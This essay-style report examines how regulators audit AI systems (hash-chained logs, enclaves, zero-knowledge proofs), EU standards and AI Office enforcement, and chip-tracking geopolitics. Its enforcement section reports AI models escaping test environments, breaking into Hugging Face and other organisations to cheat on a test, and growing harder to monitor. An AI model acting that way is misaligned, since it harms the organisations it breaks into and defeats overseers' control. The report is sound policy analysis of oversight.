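The method that needs the least computation reveals a few log entries and hides the rest. The firm computes a fingerprint of every entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint is left, which it gives to the regulator. For a log of a million entries, this takes 20 rounds. To prove that an entry was in the log, the firm reveals that entry and 20 fingerprints. The auditor recalculates the final fingerprint and compares it with the regulator's copy, without seeing any other entry. This method needs almost no computation, but the auditor still sees the entries that the firm reveals.

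A *secure enclave* lets an auditor get an answer without seeing any entries. It is a protected part of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or change its memory. Suppose the auditor wants to know how many of 10,000 summaries doctors approved in under five seconds. The auditor and the hospital agree on a short program that counts them, and the hospital runs it in the enclave. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it, together with the result, using a key the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called a device attestation. The auditor receives the number 412, checks the signature and fingerprint, and knows that the agreed program produced that number.

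The developer can use the same method to show which model is running without revealing the weights. Apple already does something similar in its Private Cloud Compute service, where an iPhone sends data only to servers that can attest to running software Apple has published for inspection.

Enclaves add little delay. Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed typical requests to a language model by less than 7 per cent, and hardly at all for the largest models. Security is the bigger problem. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server could extract the signing keys from recent Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost under $1,000. The attacker could then forge attestations, including for work on Nvidia's chips. In an audit, the organisation being examined often has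 that physical access. An attestation also can't show that the data was genuine, so the hospital could run the agreed program on a doctored log.

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets an auditor check which model generated an answer without having to trust a chip. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights, which commits it to one model. For a given request, it can then produce a mathematical proof that this model generated the answer. The auditor can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. The drawback is that proofs are slow to produce. With zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang presented in 2024, one proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes on a data-centre chip, whereas an ordinary request takes seconds. Newer chips are faster, but leading commercial models are much larger.

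Proofs for all 10,000 of a month's summaries would take 2,500 hours of computing, at 15 minutes each. Instead, the auditor could wait until the firm has deposited the log's final fingerprint and then ask for proofs of 299 summaries chosen at random, which would take about 75 hours. If the firm had used a different model for at least 1 per cent of the month's summaries, it would have a 95 per cent chance of being unable to prove at least one of those chosen. The proofs would show only that the right model had produced the summaries, which could still leave out important facts such as an allergy.

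For most audits in 2026, fingerprints and ordinary confidentiality agreements are more practical than enclaves or proofs. Enclaves are useful when the auditor doesn't expect the owner to attack the hardware. Proofs make sense for small models or for a few disputed answers.

### Work that another auditor can repeat

For a second auditor to be able to repeat an audit, the first has to write down what would count as a pass before looking at the records. Zhao, borrowing from financial auditing, calls a claim auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. To make "A doctor approves every summary" auditable, an auditor would rewrite it as "In March 2027, a signed-in doctor approved every summary, as version 3 of the hospital's policy requires, before it entered the patient's record,"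 and add that the approvals come from the patient record system and that a single exception would contradict the claim.

An auditor can find that the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. The undecidable verdict matters when records are missing. If the hospital lost the approval records for the night of 9 March while moving to a new server, a summary from that night has no approval on file, though a doctor may well have approved it. Zhao would have the auditor call that summary undecidable and report the loss as a separate failure of record keeping. A hospital could exploit this by deliberately losing records that contradict its claims, so a regulator might reasonably penalise the loss itself.

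The second auditor must also be able to draw the same sample. The first auditor can take a number that nobody controls, such as that evening's lottery result, and use it to start the program that picks the records. Anyone with the log can then reproduce the choice, and the hospital can't know in advance which summaries to tidy up.

Tests of the model are harder to repeat, because its answers are partly random and the developer may withdraw it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes a later test possible if the company agrees to run one, but outside auditors have no general right to such a test. The survey of 390 tools found no registry of audit reports, so even a carefully documented audit may be hard for the next auditor to find.

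### Standards for comparable records

A regulator with logs from 50 hospitals can compare them only if terms mean the same thing in each log. If one supplier records an approval when a doctor opens a summary and another when the doctor signs it, their approval rates cannot be compared. Common standards are meant to prevent this, but most of the relevant ones are new or unfinished.

| Document | Subject | Status |
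|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Duty to build logging into high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for providers under the Act | Harmonised since October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the Act | Draft of May 2026, awaiting approval in September |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging for AI systems in general | Final draft since August 2026 |
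| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify organisations under 42001 | Published in 2025 |
| CycloneDX and SPDX | Component lists | AI fields published in 2023 and 2024 |

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, but it gives little detail about which events. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. The Commission then checks that a standard reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must presume that a company following a listed standard complies with the part of the law the standard covers, so companies have a strong reason to adopt it.

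CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. In October 2025 they asked a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts and aimed to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Only one standard, EN 18286, was finished by October 2026. It came out in July, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and the tracking service Digital Policy Alert dates its listing to 14 October. The Commission hasn't yet asked for standards on general-purpose models, so the developer behind the hospital's assistant has only a code of practice to follow, which doesn't bring the same presumption.

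EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its business and doesn't prescribe a log format. ISO/IEC 42001 is similar but voluntary and more general, and organisations that only use AI can also adopt it. European bodies have made it a European standard, and Slovenia published its version in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026). It is still not a substitute for EN 18286. The British standards body BSI (2026) told companies that ISO/IEC 42001 omits some of what the Act requires, such as a strategy for complying with it. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that issue 42001 certificates, which should make the certificates more comparable. Even a well-earned certificate shows only that a firm has procedures for managing AI, not that its logs for a given month are complete.

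The two logging standards are closer to what an auditor needs. ISO/IEC 24970 will provide common requirements and an agreed structure for describing events (an information model), according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. The draft European standard refers to it and adds what the Act requires. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May version of that draft, has sections on events that point to hazards, changes that might legally make a product a new one, and events that help deployers monitor a system.

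These standards may still not make logs fully comparable. The German engineering association VDE explains that providers have to use risk management to identify which events to log. This is sensible because a triage system and a hiring tool fail in different ways. But two suppliers of the same kind of hospital assistant might assess the risks differently, so that only one logs how long doctors take to approve a summary. The draft is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, for which the Act itself lists what the log must contain. A health regulator could write a similar list for hospital assistants, starting with the eight fields above.

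Auditors also need access to the standards. Zhao could not get either of the two logging drafts while writing about what logs must contain. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

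## When knowledge gives an authority power

Suppose a health regulator has comparable logs from 50 hospitals and finds that the software firms serving 12 of them switch AI models without permission. Nothing changes at those hospitals until the regulator acts on the finding or the firms expect the regulator to act. Knowledge can give an authority influence in four main ways, and each requires something besides information.

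| Route | How it works | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Firms comply because they expect the authority to catch and punish them | A large enough penalty, and firms that believe in it |
| Targeted enforcement | The authority picks out offenders and orders them to change | Legal power over them, and staff to build cases |
| Bargaining | The authority offers leniency in exchange for commitments | Something the firm wants, and a way to hold it to its promise |
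| Pressure on the silent | Customers or officials assume the worst of firms that disclose nothing | Cheap, credible disclosure, and people who notice silence |

The regulator could announce that it will check every log for forbidden switches, which might deter all the firms. It could order the 12 firms to stop. It could offer six months without fines to a firm that lets an outsider check its software. Or it could publish the names of firms that share their logs, leaving hospitals to wonder about the firms not named.

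### What people infer from silence

The last route works even when the authority knows nothing about a firm. Suppose five developers had 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 serious incidents last year, and customers know only that the average was 5. The developers with 1 and 3 incidents gain by publishing their figures. The average among the other three is then 7, so the developer with 5 gains by publishing too. That raises the average of the last two to 8, so the developer with 7 also publishes. Only the developer with 9 stays silent, and customers can infer that its record is the worst.

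Economists call this "unraveling". AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026) traces it to two 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, and says it happens only where people can disclose information easily but can't easily fake it. The essay is about individuals who share AI-written character references, but the logic also fits companies, though for them it also matters whether outsiders know there is something to disclose. The New York employers who published no bias audits had little to fear from silence, because an applicant couldn't tell whether they used a hiring tool at all.

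Unraveling failed for AI developers' training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used, but many published little or nothing, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Customers evidently did not punish them enough to change that. The European Commission could tell from developers' silence which ones to contact, and in August 2026 it wrote to those that had not published the summary or had ignored its informal questions about copyright.

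### When compliance is cheaper

A firm that cares only about money gains by complying when:

probability of detection and penalty × fine > cost of compliance

Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor only if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the EU, the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the maximum for a developer just above that size is slightly more than €15 million.

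Complying is cheaper than risking the fine when the chance of being fined is greater than the cost of compliance divided by the fine. The table uses two invented yearly costs and an exchange rate of one dollar to one euro.

| Maximum fine | If compliance costs 300,000 | If compliance costs 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation: 1 million | 30% | Never pays |
| Illinois, later violation: 3 million | 10% | 67% |
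| EU: 15 million | 2% | 13% |

If compliance costs $2 million a year, a developer would pay less for a first violation in Illinois, even if it were certain to be fined. If the state fined the developer the maximum once a year for three years, it would pay $7 million in fines and save $6 million in compliance costs. The total depends on how a court counts violations. Large developers must send the state a summary of internal risks every quarter, unless they agree on another schedule. If a court counted four missing summaries as separate violations, the fines for one year could be up to $10 million. These are maximum fines, and the law ties the actual amount to the severity of the violation.

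The EU's limit also rises with a company's turnover. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the most it could pay in Illinois for a single violation would still be $3 million.

The probability in the formula is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a penalty after detection, and better visibility raises only the chance of detection. Suppose an authority detects 60 per cent of violations and penalises one in five of those it detects. The probability is then 12 per cent, just too low to make the developer spend €2 million on complying with EU rules. Better records that raise detection to 90 per cent would bring the probability to 18 per cent, which is enough. But if the authority also lost half its lawyers and penalised only one in ten detected violations, the probability would fall to 9 per cent.

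### Reputation and market access

Besides fining a developer, an authority can damage its reputation by publicising a violation. This requires no penalty, so even an authority with few lawyers can do it. If the news cost a developer 2 per cent of its $500 million revenue, it would lose $10 million, ten times Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation.

It is hard to know whether customers would react that strongly. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, Hugging Face did not publicly seek to hold OpenAI responsible and instead worked with it to repair the damage. If a company hacked by OpenAI's software was willing to cooperate, ordinary customers may not leave over a missing report.

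If the developer earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU, a three-month ban from that market would cost it about €31 million in sales, twice the maximum fine. But authorities rarely go that far. If the Commission imposed such a ban for one in every 100 violations it detected, the threat would add only about €300,000 to the expected cost of each detected violation. It would still worry a company that can't take that risk, such as one about to sell shares.

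### The AI Office's first requests

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). At about the same time, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations.

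The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, though reports differ on the date. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office, dates the letters to Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That Wednesday, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, which fits Mätzler's date. Huxiu gives 29 August, but that was when Virkkunen confirmed the requests publicly. The Commission gave the number of recipients on 1 September, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

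According to Virkkunen's interview, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but only some developers of the "most advanced" models received questions about safety. Mätzler similarly writes that developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, received additional questions. The number of companies that had to answer about safety is therefore probably well below 30, although *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (AFP and Borak, 2026) applies the figure of more than 30 to the requests as a whole. The Commission has not published a list.

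Virkkunen explained that the safety questions did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The questions covered these subjects:

- how developers protect their models from theft, by people or by AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

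The summer's incidents probably influenced the Commission's questions. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen said in October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. But the Commission would have had reason to ask most of the questions anyway, and the ones about copyright had nothing to do with escaped agents.

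Later requests were more clearly about the incidents. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems. The Commission's panel of outside scientists held a special meeting on loss of control the same day, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Constantin, relying on a Euronews report, writes that both companies had already volunteered documents, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

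By late November the Commission was asking the two companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission evidently still lacked a complete count months after the first incident became public.

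### From a request to a recall

The Act gives the Commission several further steps if it doesn't like the answers:

1. *Request for information.* Companies must reply. If one doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine for the failure to answer.
2. *Evaluation.* The AI Office tests the model or appoints independent experts to do so, after consulting a board of representatives of the member states.
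3. *Measures.* The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, though a spokesman said in September that it would do so only "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.
4. *Fine.* The Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to respond before the Commission decides.

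As far as is publicly known, the Commission had taken only the first step by early December. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, while AFP had called the August requests a preliminary step before any formal one. Both can be right, because the Commission may gather information, and even test a model, before it opens proceedings.

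The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that run it for an evaluation. Few outside auditors have had such access, which can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do, so that the developer can't learn which weaknesses they are looking for.

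The rules also let the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of a violation.

A developer can also bargain with the Commission by offering commitments. The Commission can make these binding and reopen a closed case if the developer breaks them, but it needs to know enough to tell a useful commitment from an empty one. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that a developer can announce that it has fixed a problem, or that it has shut down one model and now uses another.

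The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the Act gives the Commission no direct power to interview staff or inspect premises in such cases, unlike the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms. The AI Office therefore has to rely on written answers, documents and the models themselves. It has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, but can't oblige anyone to use it.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

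The Commission's legal position is weakest on the incidents that worry it most, because they happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to Huxiu's commentary, a model the developer never intended to release could therefore be exempt from the duties to test for risks and report serious incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around a product's entry into the market.

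The Commission replies that a developer's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. At least one provision of the Act supports this reading. It requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computation threshold, which can happen well before release. Another argument is practical. If the duties began only at release, a developer could run its most dangerous tests before they applied and then sell a safer model.

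Earlier, in May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required, and that Brussels has admitted this. If the Act did require the report, it covers at least some events in testing, but if the research exemption applies, OpenAI may have had no duty to report.

The facts of each case could matter as much as the general rule. Stan describes one of the two models that hacked Hugging Face as OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If a model was already on sale in the EU when it was tested, its developer would struggle to call it a pre-market prototype.

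The dispute matters less for some steps than others. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell general-purpose models in the EU, so they must answer questions about those models' security, whatever the status of a prototype. If a company were fined for breaking a duty during a test, the prototype's status would matter directly, and a court would probably have to settle it. A recall is of little use either way, because a company can't recall a model it never released. Pandit suggests a more suitable remedy, cutting off models' internet access until the developer has fixed its safety problems.

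### Whether 36 people can use the answers

Information that nobody reads doesn't seem to give an authority any power. Stan reported in July that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Virkkunen had told the European Parliament in June that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The figures of 36 and over 40 may describe the same unit at different times or counted differently. The Commission's own figure is better evidence of the office's size, but the difference hardly affects the objection.

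Reading the replies should be manageable. If 30 companies each sent 500 pages, 36 people reading 100 pages a day would finish in about four days. Checking whether the replies are true takes much longer. If evaluating one model took six people three months, the same 36 people could complete 24 evaluations a year if they did nothing else. They also have to read incident reports, prepare cases and keep up with new models, so they might manage only a handful.

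The Commission can get help from the EU's cybersecurity agency and a scientific panel. The panel can have up to 60 experts, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and one-third of its members can ask the Commission to send a developer a request. Outside experts can also carry out evaluations, but the Commission has to consider any contracts they had with developers in the previous 12 months. In such a small field, this rule could disqualify some of the people who know the models best.

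The objection is stronger against targeted enforcement, where officials must notice a problem before they can act on it, than against deterrence. Tax authorities examine few returns closely, yet many people report their income correctly because their return might be examined. A developer that sends the AI Office a false answer likewise can't know whether anyone will check it, and the false answer alone can lead to a fine. Unread answers can also become useful later, since the Commission has five years from a violation to impose a fine, according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). If a model escapes in 2028, officials can compare the developer's 2026 answers with what happened.

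But unread files deter companies only as long as the companies think a check is possible and would have consequences. The RubyGems case could weaken that belief, since the Commission has announced no penalty for the missing report. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, the signatories asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked for the capacity to verify developers' claims about their computing power and test results. The signatories favour strict enforcement, but they have a fair point, because after three months of questions the office had obtained more information without publicly testing whether any of it was true.

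### Who controls verification

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that authority over AI passes from technical insiders to the institutions that control verification through certificates, audits and disclosure rules. Regulators rely on these checks because even full access to a model's weights may not reveal why it gave a particular answer, and because companies and governments often have reasons to keep models secret.

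Tran argues that the United States and China can't credibly verify each other's AI, so middle powers that both sides trust could certify systems and mediate between them. Tran compares South Korea, Singapore and India as candidates for this role.

Good evidence supports the first part of the argument. Tran points out that the United States, China and the EU have all adopted oversight based on testing, filing or audits, although the main American example, the 2023 executive order, is no longer in force. The comparison with medicines also helps, because regulators approve drugs based on trials even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work.

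It is harder to show that authority has moved. A government can require audits while developers keep most of the control, as in Illinois, where developers write the framework that the auditor checks. A study of three countries chosen as likely brokers can illustrate how brokerage works. To show that verification gave those countries influence, the study would also need to compare them with similar countries that lack trusted institutions, and to separate the effect of verification from the effects of size, wealth and alliances.

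The delay to the EU's rules is some of the best evidence for Tran's general claim. The EU postponed its main duties for high-risk AI by 16 months, partly because standards from CEN and CENELEC were late. These two private organisations have no power to make law, but they affected when a law applied because companies needed their standards to show compliance. This influence came from their role in verification. They did not seek it and may not be able to use it deliberately.

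METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that a verifier has much less authority when it depends on the developer's permission than when it can compel access. METR could publish an unwelcome judgement about the company's evidence, which gave it some influence over how outsiders saw Anthropic. But Anthropic decided which documents METR received, and it could have vetoed publication of the first review. The AI Office has the legal power to compel access, but until it uses that power, it depends largely on what developers choose to write in their replies.

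## The costs of being observed and how the observed respond

The AI Office can question OpenAI because OpenAI wants to keep selling in Europe. If all the companies an authority observed left its jurisdiction, the authority would have good records but little influence. The argument that visibility gives authorities leverage therefore depends on its last premise, that the observed party stays.

Customers who leave a hub usually have several reasons. A company that moves from an American cloud to a Chinese or national one may fear surveillance or losing access, or may want a lower price. It may also dislike waiting for identity checks, which are a burden of observation even for a customer with nothing to hide.

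### Gulf customers and Huawei

The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, called for identity checks on American cloud companies' foreign customers. *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), a War on the Rocks essay that favours US influence in the Gulf, argues that this scrutiny pushed some customers there towards Chinese platforms. American providers faced extra disclosures and reviews, while Huawei had a cloud region in Riyadh and a clear path for buyers. Saudi and Emirati rules already encouraged customers to store data domestically. The essay calls the result "a procurement tilt" and concedes it was not a documented wave of migrations.

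This is weak evidence that customers left. The essay names no customer that switched and gives no figures. The identity checks never became binding, so customers would have been reacting to a rule they expected. On this account, they mostly disliked the delay. A ministry with a fixed deadline would mind a slow review even if nobody kept the file afterwards. Some buyers also used the Huawei option to bargain with American companies, which they could do without switching.

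The same essay describes a better-documented counterexample. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, which agreed to unwind its ties with Huawei and accept deeper audits. G42 accepted closer observation because it received capital and a route to American technology. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced a significant upgrade of the United Arab Emirates' status under US export rules. It cited the country's defence partnership and support for US security interests, which gives little reason to think the upgrade was a reward for the audits.

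### China's challenge to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip it had designed to meet US export limits. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* linked the summons to the Chip Security Act, then two months old. Nvidia replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips contain none of these. As far as is publicly known, the CAC has produced no evidence that the H20 can report its location or obey a remote shutdown command.

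Within weeks, Chinese authorities urged local firms to avoid the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The emphasis on this work is consistent with a fear of either spying or sudden shutdown.

Later events look more like industrial policy. In January 2026, just as Washington approved the much stronger H200 for export, Chinese customs authorities told agents that the chip could not enter the country. Officials gave no reasons, according to *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted*, a Reuters report in The Standard that mentions protecting domestic chip makers and bargaining with Washington as possible motives. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) also relayed a report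 that Beijing wanted to avoid undermining its own chip industry. Chinese companies showed little fear of tracking. Months after the CAC's warning, they had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total.

In August 2026 Beijing let in limited numbers of H200s for ByteDance and Tencent (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. That condition fits either motive, because it keeps possible trackers out of Chinese data centres and keeps the mainland market for Huawei. But a government convinced that the chips were being used to spy would probably not have let two of its largest internet companies have any. In November Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China, a day after Washington issued its new export rule (Technopolis News, 2026,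 *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*).

China is moving away from Nvidia's chips, whatever the motive. The research firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia had about 40 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025 and predicted that its share would fall to about 8 per cent in 2026, with Huawei at about 50 per cent, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the share at about 95 per cent before US export controls, so those controls explain much of the loss. The tracking proposals may have done little more than give Beijing a public reason for a policy it already wanted.

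China's recent complaints have also been about exclusion. The November export rule makes foreign data centres carry out intrusive checks on who owns their Chinese customers. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it harmed Chinese companies and supply chains, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The reported remarks did not mention the customer checks.

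Cloud companies elsewhere have fewer alternatives to Nvidia. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia reportedly told foreign providers in November to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, and quotes one reaction that this would "definitely hurt business". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US hardware company with a hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin that the new export rule added a layer of compliance, but said the company would adopt Nvidia's tracking software if that helped customers get chips. Such companies stay in view because Nvidia controls a chokepoint, the supply of scarce chips.

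### National and European clouds

Three American companies run nearly two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure services, and several governments want to depend on them less. In *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem*, Duffy lists a pilot cloud service for financial firms that India's central bank approved in late 2024, eight motions in the Dutch parliament in March 2025, and a declaration by the African Union's legislative body that July. These are evidence of intentions, but the motions and the declaration did not themselves move any data. Duffy expects most countries to end up with a mixture of local and American services because full independence costs too much.

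In Duffy's account, governments mainly fear being cut off. In June 2024 the US Treasury forced American cloud companies to drop their Russian clients, and other governments noticed how much damage this did. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* makes a similar argument, but one of its examples also involves secrecy. France's defence ministry hired the French developer Mistral in part to keep military intelligence on French servers. Canada, by contrast, has committed $2 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure, yet American companies subject to US law still operate key facilities.

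Europeans have had reason to fear both losing access to US services and having their data handed to US authorities. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after US sanctions, although Microsoft denied cutting off the court. A few weeks later, Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. Moving to a French cloud reduces both risks, so a ministry's move doesn't show which one mattered more to it.

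SWIFT is a cleaner test. In 2006 newspapers revealed that the US Treasury had been obtaining records from SWIFT, which stored copies of messages in both the Netherlands and Virginia. SWIFT responded by adding a data centre in Switzerland, and from the end of 2009 it kept messages between European customers out of the United States. Fear of a cut-off can't explain the change, because nobody was threatening to disconnect European banks at the time. The banks kept using SWIFT, but the Treasury then had to negotiate with the EU for access to those messages.

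Customers' purchases can also show what they fear. A bank worried about surveillance can encrypt its files and keep the keys, while one worried about being cut off needs a second supplier. Encryption helps less with AI because the model normally has to work on readable text, so an AI customer who fears surveillance has more reason to switch suppliers.

Moving away from American hubs reduces what the US government can see but may let other authorities see more. If the hypothetical hospital switched to a domestic cloud company, its own health regulator could demand records that were previously held in another country.

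### What observation costs the observed

Most of those who stay pay something. The remedies below make observation more tolerable, but each leaves the authority knowing less.

| Cost | Remedy | What the authority loses |
|---|---|---|
| Users' privacy | Aggregation | Rare events and individual cases |
| Trade secrets | Limited access, or verification without disclosure | Copies to study later, or answers to questions nobody planned |
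| Compliance expense | Exemptions for small firms | Sight of small operators |
| Sensitive records in one place | Deletion dates | Evidence of slow harms |

*Aggregation* means that the hospital sends the regulator totals and keeps the patients' conversations, but totals can still expose someone. If a regulator publishes that six hospitals made 4,212 requests about a rare disease, and five of them have published figures that add up to 4,211, then the sixth made one request, and its staff may know which patient it was about.

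*Differential privacy* is a standard defence. The regulator adds random noise to each published total, so that including or removing any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the regulator chooses ε. For a simple count, noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. That is negligible for a count of a million requests, but a count of 20 dangerous errors has about a one in five chance of being off by 15 or more, so the regulator could miss a serious fault or see one that doesn't exist. If a patient may have up to ten records, protecting the patient takes ten times as much noise.

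Aggregation doesn't protect trade secrets, because one company's secrets can't be combined into a meaningful total. A developer can instead let an auditor read documents on its premises without copying them, as Illinois allows, but the auditor then has no copy to consult if a detail becomes important a year later. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs reveal even less, but the auditor can use them to answer only the question that the parties agreed on. For example, an auditor who never sees the prompts won't notice that doctors are using an AI assistant for something nobody thought to ask about.

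Compliance costs are heaviest for small firms relative to their revenue. If record keeping costs $300,000 a year regardless of a firm's size, it takes 0.06 per cent of revenue from a developer with $500 million and 30 per cent from one with $1 million. Exempting small firms removes this burden, but the authority may then miss a small firm that supplies a hospital. Without an exemption, some small firms will close or sell through a large platform. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a think tank paper from a project supported by Amazon and Microsoft, points out that a state can monitor a few large firms more easily than many small ones, but that large firms are also better placed to capture the state. If compliance costs leave an industry with fewer, larger firms, an authority might therefore see more of what the industry does but have less power over it.

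Gathering records in one place also attracts thieves. In 2024 US officials confirmed that Chinese state hackers had broken into American telephone companies and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign government can end up using access that was meant for domestic investigators. Nvidia makes a similar argument about the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for officials that the US government introduced in 1993. Researchers soon found flaws in it.

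Nvidia's argument is strongest against a shutdown switch built into every chip. The company distinguishes such hardware from software that customers run with their "knowledge and consent". That distinction has been harder to defend since November, when Nvidia made its location software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, which must now accept it to get chips. The resulting list of the locations of more than 100,000 chips would interest a foreign intelligence service.

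Deleting records after a set time limits the damage from a breach. If hospitals make a million requests a month, a thief could steal six million records from a store that keeps them for six months, or 60 million from one that keeps them for five years. But a shorter limit also removes evidence the authority would need to investigate a harm that takes years to appear, such as bias in a hiring tool. Keeping the records' fingerprints after deletion helps a little, because an investigator can use them to check whether a copy found elsewhere is genuine.

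### Registers and a government's critics

A register of AI users could also help a government punish its critics. One court has found that the Trump administration retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism. The government knew from its own contracts which agencies used Claude. With a register of AI users, it could also have identified Anthropic's private customers and pressured them.

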